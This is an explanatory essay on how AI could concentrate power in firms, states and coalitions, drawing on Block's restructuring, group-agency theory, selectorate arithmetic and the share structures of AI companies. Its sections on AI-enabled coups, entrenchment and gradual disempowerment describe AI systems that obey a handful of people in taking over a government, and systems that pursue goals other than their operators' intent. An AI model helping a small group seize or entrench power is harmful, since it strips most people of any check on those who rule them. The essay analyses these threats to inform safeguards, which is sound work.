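# Whose interests AI-driven firms, states and coalitions serve, and how to measure whether power is concentrating

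## What is an AI-driven collective actor, and when is power concentrated in it?

A collective actor is an organisation, such as a firm, a state or a coalition, that makes and carries out decisions as a unit. It is AI-driven when it relies on artificial intelligence for a substantial part of its work or decisions. Scholars have long studied how organisations behave and whom they serve, but only recently has software been able to do some of the reasoning that managers and officials used to do. Three questions, which often have different answers, help to describe any such organisation: who decides what it does (control), who gains from what it does (benefit), and who could limit, correct or remove the people who decide (checks).

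### The case of Block

The American payments company Block runs Square for merchants and Cash App for consumers. In February 2026 its co-founder and head, Jack Dorsey, announced about 4,000 job cuts, which would reduce its staff from over 10,000 to just under 6,000. Fortune (2026) reported that he tied the cuts to AI. Some weeks later, in *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, Dorsey and Botha proposed having AI do the managers' work. In their account, a middle manager mostly carries information up and down a chain. Block's staff work remotely and leave a written record of nearly everything, so an AI system can read that record and track what people are building and where they are stuck. Another model represents customers, based on their transactions. A further layer of software then puts together offers. Their example is a restaurant heading into a slow season. Without a product manager deciding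 to build the offer, the software detects the pattern, assembles a short loan with a suitable repayment schedule, and offers it before the owner has thought of looking for credit.

In Dorsey and Botha's essay, people still handle ethical decisions, novel situations and decisions on which the company's survival may depend. Munis (2026) read the essay as predicting that middle management will disappear completely. That slightly overstates the prediction, because Dorsey and Botha keep a role for "player-coaches" who both build things and develop staff. They also say the change is in its early stages.

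Class B shares make up a tenth of Block's shares but carry 52.8% of the votes. Block (2026), in the proxy statement for its annual meeting, reports 60.0 million Class B shares with ten votes each and 535.7 million Class A shares with one. TipRanks reprints the company's warning that the Class B holders include executives, employees, directors and their affiliates. People Matters' *Block co-founder Jack Dorsey envisions AI replacing middle management in future workplace* notes that Roelof Botha, Dorsey's co-author, is Block's lead independent director. One of the people best placed to question the plan therefore helped to write it. Shareholders proposed a technology committee on the board, but the directors recommended a vote against it, and a vote in favour would not have bound them.

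The gains are harder to attribute. Block's shares closed at $54.53 on the day of the announcement and rose to nearly $69 after hours, according to another Fortune (2026) report, but the company had also just published a 24% rise in quarterly gross profit. *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth* (CNA, 2026) reported third-quarter adjusted operating income of $923 million, up from $480 million a year earlier, and credited Cash App and steady consumer spending. Shareholders have done well, but not only because of AI, while about 4,000 people lost jobs at a company whose median employee earned $222,772 in 2025. Dorsey's own reported compensation that year was $2.75, which shows that salary is a poor guide to who runs a firm.

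The Class B holders could stop the plan if they voted together, so control inside Block is fairly concentrated. Courts and regulators have some outside control over Block, and merchants can move to a rival. Whether Block has concentrated power over anyone outside it is a separate question, which the size of its AI programme does not settle.

### Can an organisation have goals of its own?

Saying that Block "wants" to move faster treats a company as if it had a mind. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) defends this way of talking. List defines an agent as something with states that represent how things are (beliefs), states that motivate it (goals), and a capacity to act on its surroundings in pursuit of its goals in line with its beliefs. Firms, courts and states can meet these conditions. List argues that they do by looking at how we explain their behaviour. Economists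 model firms as profit maximisers, and scholars of international relations model states as players in a game, because they cannot otherwise make sense of what these bodies do. List reasons that if an explanation requires a property, we are provisionally justified in taking that property to be real, and physicists accept gravity on the same grounds.

The argument does not apply to every group. Pedestrians on a street do not form an agent, and neither do workers on strike, because an observer can explain their cooperation person by person. A group whose members disagree can still be an agent.

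*Groups as fictional agents* (Moen, 2023) sets out a more technical reason for crediting groups with views of their own, using three voters and three linked propositions. Suppose the voters are directors deciding whether AI should replace a claims department.

| | The system works as well as the staff | If it does, the firm should replace the staff | The firm should replace the staff |
|---|---|---|---|
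| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's views are inconsistent even though each director's are consistent. The board gets rid of the department if it votes on the two reasons and lets the conclusion follow, but keeps it if it votes on the conclusion alone. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can accept every consistent set of opinions, weigh the members equally, treat all propositions alike and still guarantee a complete and consistent result. To stay coherent, a group must sometimes adopt a view that most of its members reject, and List and Pettit take this as evidence that the group forms its own judgments.

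Moen accepts the theorem but rejects the inference, because individuals can still steer the result. Director C, for example, opposes the replacement. Under the reasons-first procedure, she can save the department by reporting B's opinions instead of her own, because the middle proposition then fails by two votes to one. Whoever picks the procedure or decides which propositions come to a vote has even more influence. Moen therefore considers the group agent a useful fiction. Before him, Anthony Quinton thought talk of group agents was plainly metaphorical, and Thomas Hobbes held that a group speaks only through whoever has the authority to speak for it. In *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*, Pettit (2014) rejects these views, as well as the view that group agents are just a modelling device.

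We can ask whom an organisation serves without first settling this dispute. Moen's analysis is a good reason to look for the person who set the agenda behind a corporate decision, while List's is a reason not to assume that a new chief executive will necessarily change what a company pursues.

### What changes when software does part of the reasoning

List notes that a group is made up of people, whereas people typically only cause an AI system to exist. A firm made up of people cannot act unless some of them act, but a lending system, once running, could make the restaurant its offer without anyone at the company doing anything.

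This also complicates Moen's argument. In his example of deliberation, the members do the reasoning behind a collective decision in their own heads. When software does some of that reasoning, a sceptic about group agency has to trace the outcome to the people who built the system, chose its data or set its targets. Those people have power similar to that of a chair who fixes the agenda, but over far more decisions than any chair could oversee.

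Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. List would hold people responsible for what a group or an AI system does only to the extent that they carried out the act, authorised it, or designed the structure that produced it. Automation removes many of the people who carry out such acts. This may leave a "responsibility gap", a harm that we would blame on a person if a person had done it, but for which nobody is fully responsible. Such gaps existed before AI. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987, almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the courts held no one responsible to a degree that seemed to fit the harm.

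In a more recent example, from government, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system named Diella in September 2025 as a "minister" in charge of overseeing all public procurement (Tirana Times, *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis*, 2025). Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice Diella's avatar uses, later asked a court to suspend that use. According to the German broadcaster DW, she named the Council of Ministers, the state's information agency, the private company involved in making the avatar, and Rama as defendants. Although the software was called a minister, people had still authorised and designed it, and a court could still hear a claim against them.

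Economists have long called the difficulty of getting others to act on one's behalf the principal-agent problem. (An "agent" here is someone who acts for another person, the principal.) The agent usually knows more about the work than the principal does and has their own aims, and monitoring the agent takes time and money. Shareholders rely in this way on directors, who rely on executives, who rely on managers. Voters rely on politicians, who rely on officials.

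AI may affect these relationships differently. The kind of system Dorsey and Botha describe would let the head of a company see what staff are doing without a manager's interpretation, but it would not by itself let shareholders see what the head of the company is doing. If executives gain this information and owners, voters or regulators do not, executives' control grows while their accountability to outsiders stays the same or weakens. Outsiders could in principle demand access to the same records. The AI system is also an imperfect agent, since it may pursue something other than what its operators intended.

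### Power, and where it comes from

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs define power as an actor's ability to secure outcomes it favours, including when others resist. They adapt this from the German sociologist Max Weber, who defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can carry out his own will despite resistance. The American political scientist Robert Dahl made the idea observable. In 1957 he proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do, and in *Who Governs?* (1961) he studied New Haven by recording whose side prevailed on contested issues.

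Critics soon replied that this method misses disputes that never reach a decision because someone has kept them off the agenda. Steven Lukes, in *Power: A Radical View* (1974), added a form of power that is even harder to detect: shaping what people want, so that they have no grievance to raise. Block illustrates all three forms on a small scale. The technology committee was on the ballot, where Dahl could have counted the votes, but the reorganisation was not. Software that offers a restaurant owner a loan before the owner has thought of borrowing influences the wish to borrow. The offer may help the restaurant, and anyone who calls it power in Lukes's sense has to say what the owner would otherwise have wanted, which is the standing difficulty with his account.

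All of these are forms of power *over* other people. Power *to* do things is different, because everyone can have more of it at once. For example, a shopkeeper whose AI system keeps her books can do more without making anyone else worse off. Power over others is relative, so a few actors can pull further ahead of a population even as that population becomes more capable every year. Figures on how many people use AI don't measure this gap.

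In *The Sources of Social Power* (vol. 1, 1986), the sociologist Michael Mann distinguishes four sources of power. Ideological power comes from command of meanings, norms and beliefs; economic power from production and exchange; military power from organised force; and political power from the state's central regulation of a territory. AI affects all four, through chatbots and recommendation systems, automated work, drones and surveillance, and the software of public administration, respectively. Actors can use one kind of power to gain another, as when a rich person funds a political party, but the conversion is unreliable. A company may dominate its market and still lose to a government in court. A claim that power is concentrated should therefore name the domain in which a few actors hold most of it.

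### What concentration of power is not

Income inequality often accompanies concentrated power, but either can occur without the other. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the research organisation Forethought, described a future America in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. Voters there are content because they are getting rich, and they elect whoever offers the best material rewards. Income statistics could look excellent in this scenario, even though a small group working behind the scenes settles foreign policy and investment and shapes what people believe.

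A large market share is also weaker evidence of concentrated power than it seems. Stead and Hobbs report that NVIDIA's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors. Such shares give a company leverage, but we can't infer from them whether it can get its way against a determined government, or how soon a rival could enter the market.

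Lastly, power might pass from people to AI systems. This would not necessarily concentrate it, because a great many AI systems could share that power, with no people holding any. Conversely, AI systems that obey their operators perfectly could give five people nearly all power.

Hadshar also distinguishes concentration that someone seeks from concentration that emerges. According to Qureshi, who interviewed her, Hadshar thinks gradual processes, such as rising economic inequality or people becoming less able to understand the world, could be as dangerous as an AI-enabled military coup. Many cases would presumably involve both sought and emergent concentration.

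### A definition of the extreme case, and two tests

Stead and Hobbs call power concentration extreme when AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire enough power to severely disempower a majority of people, and this becomes entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. All three parts (acquisition, disempowerment and entrenchment) are required.

An actor can acquire power through uneven access to AI software or hardware, or by combining AI with something it already has, such as a security service. Compute is the computing capacity that developers use to train and run AI systems. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. Open weights make it harder for an actor to have exclusive access to the software, though users still need compute to run it.

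Disempowerment may be political, economic, military or epistemic (control over what people can know). Entrenchment makes a lead permanent. A ruler may stop needing the generals and officials who could once have removed him, or the public may lose the leverage that its labour and cooperation gave it. Values built into AI systems may also outlast the people who chose them. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* also argues that those in power would probably use their AI advantage to secure their position.

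Suppose a hypothetical company's AI model does the accounts of four-fifths of the businesses on a continent. The company charges high fees, and its founders become the richest people alive. Two competitors sell systems built on open-weight models, customers can switch within a year, and a competition authority has opened a case that the company may well lose. This case involves acquisition and real harm to customers, but it doesn't meet the definition. Most people keep their vote, their work and their access to information, so they are not disempowered, and the company's position is not entrenched because it is still open to challenge.

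In a hypothetical country, the president and the head of the only company with a frontier model together control the AI systems that run the police, tax collection and armed forces. The systems obey only these two people. Elections continue, but the same systems screen the candidates and filter the news. Other countries depend on the company's compute for their hospitals and power grids, cannot defend themselves against its weapons, and accept the terms they receive. When the president dies, the systems enforce the succession he chose. This case meets all three parts. If the army still consisted of conscripts who might refuse an order, entrenchment would be in doubt, even with the same figures for chips, revenue and compute.

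The definition sets no threshold for "severely" or "meaningfully". It is also unclear which population the majority refers to. Stead and Hobbs speak elsewhere of global disempowerment, so a dictatorship complete within one mid-sized country might not qualify. In their explanation, the actor uses its power to disempower others, which fits a coup better than the emergent processes that worry Hadshar, where people may lose their say without anyone intending it. Entrenchment is the hardest part to measure because it is a claim about what opponents will be unable to do later. Proposed measures such as the AI Power Disparity Index can more readily track present imbalances.

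## What makes organisations serve people, and could AI weaken it?

People can undo a concentration of power more easily if those at the top still need something from them. A government that needs soldiers has to fear mutiny, and a company that needs staff has to pay them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this need has done much to keep economies and states useful to ordinary people, and that AI could remove it without anyone planning to seize power. The paper uses "gradual disempowerment" to mean a loss of human influence that builds up in small steps until people can no longer reverse it.

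### The dependence argument

People keep large organisations in line partly through explicit controls, such as votes, boycotts and strikes. Kulveit and colleagues think an implicit control may matter more, namely that an economy or state that runs on human work has to leave people able and willing to do it. In their example, a customer can reliably buy a cup of coffee because farmers, hauliers and baristas work for pay, whether or not they care about her. She can afford it because somebody pays for her work too.

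Each of the roles below gives people something to withhold.

| Role | What the organisation gets | What people can do with that | What might replace them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | Output | Strike, resign, bargain over pay | AI systems and, later, robots |
| Taxpayer | Revenue | Demand a say in return | Taxes on the profits of AI companies |
| Customer | Sales | Boycott, buy elsewhere | Sales to other firms and to governments |
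| Official | Administration | Object, delay | Software that applies the rules directly |
| Soldier or police officer | Force | Refuse an order, stand aside in a revolt | Surveillance and autonomous weapons |

The argument that AI threatens this arrangement needs four premises:

1. Firms and states serve people partly because they need them in these roles.
2. AI will be able to fill the roles.
3. Competition will push most organisations to use AI in this way.
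4. Votes, laws and consumer choice will not protect people for long once nobody needs them.

None of these requires an AI system to disobey anyone. Every system could do exactly what its operator asked while people's influence drained away.

Kulveit and colleagues also expect a loss of influence in one area to spread to others. The tobacco industry used its money to sway legislation and public attitudes, and companies that profit from automation could do the same. An ideology that ruins the people who hold it tends to die out with them, which has limited how harmful a culture can become. That limit would weaken if AI systems could repeat and adapt an ideology without human followers.

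People could lose power in a mild or severe way. In relative disempowerment, they grow richer but lose influence over important decisions. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and some people can no longer afford necessities even though the economy looks rich in the statistics.

### How much does need explain?

States must have reasons to look after people besides needing them. Drago and Laine (2025) make a closely related argument in *The Intelligence Curse* and name two other causes: the liberal and individualist ideas of the Enlightenment, and the wealth and technology that made help affordable. They expect AI to add to the wealth and to affect the ideas in complicated ways. They think only rulers' incentives clearly get worse.

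Being needed does not guarantee people decent treatment, because it gives them leverage only if they can also refuse. Slaveholders depended entirely on the labour of enslaved people but gave them almost nothing for it, because violence stopped enslaved people from withholding their labour. People can also be treated well without being needed. Few employers or generals need pensioners in rich democracies, but pensioners receive a great deal of public money because they have votes, relatives and a widely accepted claim to support.

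Even rulers who invested in people because they needed them may have needed their obedience more than their skills. Kulveit and colleagues treat mass schooling as a response to the state's dependence on its citizens. Their references include a 2022 study by the political scientist Agustina Paglayan, who traces the growth of state primary schooling in part to rulers who had lived through internal conflict and wanted to teach obedience. Such rulers still depended on their citizens' compliance, but a ruler who built schools to prevent revolt might give them up sooner than one who built them to train engineers, if surveillance could prevent revolt at lower cost.

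The premise is therefore plausible in a weak form, in which organisations' need for people is one of several reasons they serve them. It is hard to test how much this need matters, because no modern state has ever done without its people. Oil states come closest because they need their citizens less than most states do, and how well they serve them varies widely.

### Can AI fill the roles, and would organisations let it?

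Drago and Laine describe how a large office-based company might automate from the bottom up, which they call pyramid replacement. In their hypothetical, set in 2030, a new AI system does a junior employee's tasks 20% faster and 10% better for $10,000 a year. Few companies would sack everyone on the day of its release. Most would hire fewer juniors, then lay people off during a recession or after a bad quarter. Better systems would then take over the work of managers until only the top executives remained, and a few companies would replace even them. Real companies may not follow this order. Dorsey and Botha's plan for Block, for example, starts in the middle of the pyramid.

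Competition pushes firms to replace people with AI. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Kulveit and colleagues point out that employers pay minimum wages and social contributions for people but almost nothing comparable for software. The expectation of being replaced can be enough to start the process, since neither a firm nor a student has much reason to pay for training in a skill that may soon be worthless. States face similar pressure from rival states, and their leaders have a further motive to use AI because a system that works as intended does not take bribes, build a following of its own or object on grounds of conscience.

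Laws, unions, costs and sceptical managers could all slow this down. Drago and Laine concede this, and add that robots lag behind software and that some professions sell trust or prestige as well as output. Forecasts of full automation also vary with the wording of the question. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could automate all human *tasks* by 2047, but all human *occupations* only by 2116. The two dates should be much closer together, so neither deserves much confidence.

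Future wages depend a lot on whether some work remains that only people can do. The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh simulated several paths in 2024. In the one Drago and Laine stress, the share of tasks left to humans keeps shrinking and wages plummet. In another, that share drops steeply and then levels off, and wages fall sharply but later recover. The economic writer Matthew Barnett, whom Drago and Laine also quote, guessed that there was a one-in-three chance of wages falling below subsistence before 2045. These are conditional projections and one person's guess, not data on what workers earn.

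People would also have to lose most of the roles in the table before their leverage disappeared. A clerk who loses her job to automation still votes, and her brother may be in the army. Partial automation can even give the remaining workers more leverage, because a strike by the few technicians who keep a data centre running could stop far more than a strike by the clerks it replaced.

### A ruler with 50 units to spend

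Selectorate theory gives the dependence argument a simple mathematical form. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set it out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate is everyone with a recognised say in choosing the ruler. The winning coalition, of size W, is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler needs to stay in office. In a democracy W is a large share of the voters, and in a military junta it may be a few dozen officers.

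Suppose a ruler has 50 units to spend. He can divide them among his W supporters, who then receive 50/W each, or spend them on a public good, such as clean water, that is worth 1 unit to every person in the country. His supporters get more from private rewards as long as W is below 50, because 50/W is then greater than 1.

| Supporters needed (W) | Private reward for each | Public good, for each | What the supporters prefer |
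|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 1 | Public good |
| 100 | 0.5 | 1 | Public good |
| 50 | 1 | 1 | Indifferent |
| 10 | 5 | 1 | Private rewards |

Suppose AI now replaces most of the officers and officials, so that W falls from 1,000 to 10 in a country of a million people. The ruler stops paying for water, though his character and budget haven't changed. His ten supporters gain 4 units each, 40 in all, and the other 999,990 people lose 1 unit each.

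A richer ruler would not necessarily behave better. If he had 500 units and water still cost 50, paying for it would take 5 units of private reward from each of his ten supporters and give each of them back 1. A lower price would help, because supporters prefer a public good once its cost per supporter is less than its value to each of them. Ten supporters would therefore want the water if it cost less than 10 units. AI might make medical advice or teaching that cheap. Supporters who are already very rich may also care less about the next private reward. A ruler who depends on a tiny coalition could therefore still provide good public services, but he is much less likely to allow a free press or freedom of assembly, which cost little but help people organise against him.

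A small coalition is also easier to keep loyal. Suppose 10,000 people belong to the selectorate and a challenger would pick supporters from it at random. A defector would have a 10% chance of a place in a new coalition of 1,000, but only a 0.1% chance in a coalition of ten. Because defecting is so risky in the smaller coalition, the ruler can pay his ten supporters less than the full 50 units and keep the rest.

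Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone objected in 2008 that the book's statistical tests of the theory had not properly separated coalition size from democracy in general. Morrow and his co-authors accepted the criticism of the method and ran new tests, reporting that coalition size had a significant effect in the predicted direction for 28 of 31 public goods and private benefits. Those tests compare human governments, so applying their results to a government that runs on AI is an extrapolation.

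The fall from 1,000 to 10 is also an assumption for the arithmetic, not an estimate. It fits an autocracy best, because the supporters an autocrat needs are often the soldiers and officials whom software might replace. In a democracy, electoral law makes voters essential, and a clerk whose job is automated can still vote. W would shrink there only if a government could ignore an election result and still have its orders carried out. AI might also add essential supporters, because a ruler who relies on autonomous weapons needs the engineers who maintain them and the company that supplies the chips.

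### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine apply similar reasoning to companies as well as states. They argue that powerful organisations look after people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because people can affect whether leaders stay in power. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, would undercut the first reason directly and the second indirectly. The "intelligence curse" is the resulting loss of any incentive to invest in people.

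The name comes from the "resource curse" of rentier states, which live off oil or minerals instead of taxing their citizens' work. Advanced AI resembles oil in that it takes a lot of capital to develop, is likely to be controlled by a few organisations, and could bring in revenue without much help from the general population. Drago and Laine expect the effect to be stronger with AI, because oil runs out, which gives a ruler a reason to develop other industries, and because an oil state still needs people to staff its army and ministries.

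Drago and Laine argue that demand for human teachers doesn't ensure funding for schools, in answer to the common objection that people will always want humans in some jobs. Parents may prefer a human teacher, but a government that gains nothing from an educated workforce has less reason to pay for one. This argument applies to a government that treats schools purely as an investment, but is weaker for one that funds them because parents vote.

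They argue that if most people had no income, the remaining powerful organisations and very rich individuals would trade land, energy, computing and robots with one another to pursue their own goals, such as a colony on Mars or simply security. In the extreme case, much of the economy could run without human consumers. By contrast, consumer spending makes up around 70% of US GDP today, according to Kulveit and colleagues. Companies that sell to households would lose their market before the change was complete, so they would have a strong reason to lobby for measures that keep money in people's hands.

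The intelligence curse yields a testable prediction. Drago and Laine would treat a shift from taxing people's incomes to taxing AI companies, on the scale of an oil state's reliance on oil, as a sign that the curse had begun. For comparison, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average revenue of states in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, in 2022. Such a shift would show that a state's finances depended less on its people, but revenue figures can't show whether the state then treated them worse.

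### Fewer people who could say no

Nothing described so far requires anyone to seek power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, examine the deliberate version, in which one person or a small group uses advanced AI to take over a government. They consider systems that surpass the best human experts in fields that matter for seizing power. They judge that leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to try, and that established democracies are also at risk.

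The general mechanism is again that leaders stop depending on other people. Even a dictator needs soldiers to apply force and civil servants to run the state, and any of them may refuse. Large projects of every kind have had this limit. 80,000 Hours cites the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon, which employs about 1.5 million. The leaders of such projects have to persuade their workers that the work is at least acceptable. AI systems that obeyed a handful of people would not need persuading, and replacing workers with them would remove the many small refusals that can stop an unlawful order.

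Automation does not have to work out this way. Drago and Laine say that AI armies would probably answer to fewer people than today's armies do, but that their designers could write limits on their use into code, whereas today's armies rely on social norms. They are unsure whether coups would become easier or harder on balance. The safeguards 80,000 Hours lists include training AI systems to follow the law, checking them for hidden loyalties, and giving legislatures and auditors access to their own capable systems. Some safeguards against one group help another. Hadshar told Qureshi that government oversight of AI companies might make a takeover by a company less likely but abuse by officials more likely.

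The argument depends on a forecast of what AI will be able to do and a claim about what prevents coups now. The claim is hard to check because mature democracies have almost no coups, as 80,000 Hours notes. There are too few cases to tell whether law, professional habit or the need for accomplices protects these democracies.

### Could votes and laws stand on their own?

Qureshi objected that groups in countries like the United States campaigned for decades to win the vote, and asked Hadshar why anyone would accept losing it merely because the economy had changed. Hadshar agreed that she does not expect people to lose the vote, but she imagines it deciding less. In the future America she describes, small groups within the parties choose the candidates. These groups increasingly delegate the choice to AI systems run by large technology companies, and the systems favour candidates those companies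 like. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar change inside government, where politicians rely on AI to advise them on which laws to pass, to draft those laws, and eventually to explain what the law is.

Neither of these possibilities follows from economic irrelevance alone. Voters could punish a party that let a supplier's software pick its candidates, provided they found out. As the pensioners show, a vote can protect people whose work nobody needs. But a vote takes effect only because officials count it, judges uphold it and soldiers accept it. Unemployed citizens may keep a good deal of power if people still fill those posts and are free to refuse. If automated systems replace those people, the vote depends on whoever controls the systems. Automating administration and force therefore seems a more serious threat to democracy than automating ordinary jobs, although most public discussion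 is about jobs.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) presents a formal model of how officials could lose expertise as governments delegate to AI. It assumes that AI-run information systems keep drawing attention to vivid crises. In the model, governments respond by moving money and analysts from prevention to emergencies, and they delegate more decisions to AI because human deliberation looks slow. The people who could have questioned the AI's recommendations lose practice or leave. Once expertise falls below a critical level, rebuilding it costs more than any government under pressure will pay. In Sahoo's simulations, this happens after 15 to 20 years, or after 25 to 35 years if governments add ways to contest decisions and reserve some attention for high-impact problems.

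Those numbers come from a simulation and don't describe any actual government. The simulation can show that its assumptions lead to the result, but finding out whether officials really lose judgement at that rate requires observation. Researchers could study this in any ministry that delegates casework to software. Sahoo would give prevention budgets constitutional protection and reserve some decisions for human deliberation, accepting that both measures would waste money.

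That formal controls fail once dependence has gone remains theory. The selectorate model and Sahoo's simulation make it more precise without testing it.

### Would competition keep power spread out?

Power is fairly widely spread today. 80,000 Hours, which considers extreme power concentration one of the world's most pressing problems, points out that no single company earns as much as 1% of world output and that over two billion people live in electoral democracies. It also gives reasons why power might stay distributed by default. AI may turn out less capable than many expect, particularly at persuasion or at speeding up AI research, in which case no developer could keep a long lead. Progress may come to depend less on enormous training runs and more on the computing used when a model answers, which more companies could afford. If the market stays competitive, consumers will get steadily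 better models. People who doubt that an AI system will obey them also have a reason not to rely on it to seize power.

Voters, journalists, rival companies and most of today's elites would also resist, because they stand to lose if a small group takes charge. Hadshar suggested to Qureshi that AI tools might help many people, each with a little leverage, to coordinate faster than majorities ever could. She also noted that rival powers helped to bring down both Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, so several competing AI powers would be safer in this respect than one. But several powers might still agree to divide the world's resources and have AI systems enforce the agreement permanently, if that ever becomes technically possible.

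Competition between organisations does not necessarily give leverage to the people outside them. A hundred companies with equally good AI cannot easily overcharge or dictate terms to one another, but all of them may still have stopped hiring. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition itself drives people out, since a firm or state that keeps them for their own sake falls behind. They cite MacInnes and co-authors, who argued in 2024 that a technology that looks beneficial can leave people worse off if it gives unequal states an edge over equal ones. Competition therefore protects well against a single dominant company or a coup, but poorly against a general loss of bargaining power. Drago and Laine want developers to build tools that make people more productive and, later, AI systems that answer to individual users, but they do not expect the market to do this unprompted.

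### Living off capital, or off the state

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren Millidge (2025) doubts that owning the machines would keep people in charge if they lost their leverage as workers. He allows that living comfortably on the returns while contributing little to production may be close to the best outcome one could hope for. As Kulveit and colleagues summarise his case, the English landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a very strong position but still lost power to entrepreneurs, because growth was rapid and came from assets the aristocracy did not own.

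The comparison has limits. An aristocrat's wealth lay in land, whereas a modern investor can hold a fund that buys into new companies when they go public. The aristocracy also lost power to other people, and many of its members stayed rich. A harder problem is that somebody has to enforce property rights. Kulveit and colleagues mention Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz's 2018 concern that people outcompeted by machines might be too weak to defend their property.

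Drago and Laine worry about nearly the opposite. They expect whoever holds substantial capital when AI replaces labour to keep a permanent advantage, because money will then buy any amount of talent and nobody will be able to rise by ability alone. This contradicts Millidge's view of what happens to owners, but on either view most people are badly placed because they own little.

Governments could still tax the gains from automation and share them out, and 80,000 Hours accepts that democracies' ordinary regulatory response might be enough. But a government would first need an identifiable taxpayer. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new legal form, the "algorithmic corporation", which AI systems would run and identifiable humans would have to own. It is mainly meant to let courts trace harm to an owner and take assets away from AI systems that misbehave, but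 it would work equally well for collecting tax. It would also separate benefit from control more completely than Block's share structure does, because owners would collect the gains while software made most of the decisions.

Drago and Laine doubt that redistribution would last. A state that paid everyone a basic income out of AI profits might fall behind a rival that put the money into more AI, and few states would pay people who are not their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government needs its citizens' cooperation when it depends on their taxes, but that this dependence reverses when citizens live on government payments. Redistribution could therefore provide people with an income but also give the state power over everyone who receives it. How much power would depend on the form redistribution takes. A legislature can cut a yearly benefit in an ordinary budget, but to take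 back shares that people own outright, it would have to change property law and find judges and officials willing to apply the change.

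## Who controls the AI companies, and for whom must they act?

Owning shares in an AI company would give people a claim on its gains, but not necessarily a say in what it does. A share can carry a cash-flow right, which is a claim on dividends and on the price if someone buys the company, and a voting right, which lets shareholders elect the directors who hire and dismiss the chief executive. A company can sell cash-flow rights to the public while its founders keep most of the voting rights, as several American companies that build frontier models have done.

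### Ten votes a share

Suppose a company has 100 shares. Its founder owns ten, with ten votes each, and the public owns the other 90, with one vote each. The founder casts 100 of the 190 votes, or 52.6%, and wins any vote that a simple majority decides. The public has 47.4% of the votes but cannot outvote her. Voting power indices are meant to measure this gap between votes and influence. If the company pays out $100 million in dividends, she receives $10 million. She also bears 10% of any losses, so if she has the company spend $50 million on a project that only she wants, it costs her $5 million and the public $45 million.

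If a founder owns a fraction s of a company's shares, and each of her shares carries k votes while every other share carries one, she holds ks / (ks + 1 − s) of the votes. She has a majority if s exceeds 1/(k + 1). With ten-vote shares, that threshold is one eleventh of the shares, or about 9.1%.

The founder in the example has such a small majority that she could lose control by raising money. If the company sells 20 more one-vote shares, she will have 100 of 210 votes, or 47.6%. Alphabet, Google's parent, avoids this by issuing some shares with no votes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a special share that carries a fixed percentage of the vote no matter how many other shares exist.

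Investors dislike these arrangements but buy the shares anyway. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter. In 2025, 41% of companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of share, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Technology companies with more than one class beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. That doesn't show that founder control helps a company, because founders can most easily demand extra votes when investors are already competing to invest.

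### Who chooses the directors

| Company | Who chooses the directors | Legal form |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, appoints all of them | Public benefit corporation |
| Anthropic | A trust elects four of the seven; the co-founders normally decide the other three | Public benefit corporation |
| Alphabet | Shareholders, with Larry Page and Sergey Brin casting just over half the votes | Ordinary corporation |
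| Meta | Shareholders, with Mark Zuckerberg casting about 61% of the votes | Ordinary corporation |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Shareholders, with Elon Musk holding a large majority of the votes | Ordinary corporation |

Alphabet's shares carry one vote, ten votes or none. Page and Brin, who founded Google, own most of the ten-vote shares and together hold a majority of the votes, but neither has a majority alone. At Meta, Zuckerberg can outvote all other shareholders, although he owns only about 13% of the shares. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that Meta for years resisted shareholders who tried to raise children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns on the same subject. The pressure that led to this payment did not depend on those shareholders' votes.

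Musk's AI company, xAI, merged into his rocket company in February 2026, and the combined business went public in June. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that holders of its ten-vote Class B shares elect a majority of the board by themselves, and that both classes elect the rest together. Before the listing, Musk held 12.3% of the Class A shares and 93.6% of the Class B shares, which gave him 85.1% of the votes, according to investingLive's *SpaceX files for Nasdaq IPO with Musk retaining 85.1% voting control* (2026). Only the Class B holders can remove him as chief executive or chairman. The overseers of several investment funds objected in a letter that Musk could therefore lose his job only by voting against himself, Fortune (2026) reported. They had estimated that he would have 79% of the votes with 42% of the equity. SpaceX's rules also force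 some shareholder disputes into private arbitration instead of court, the Reuters journalist Wang reported.

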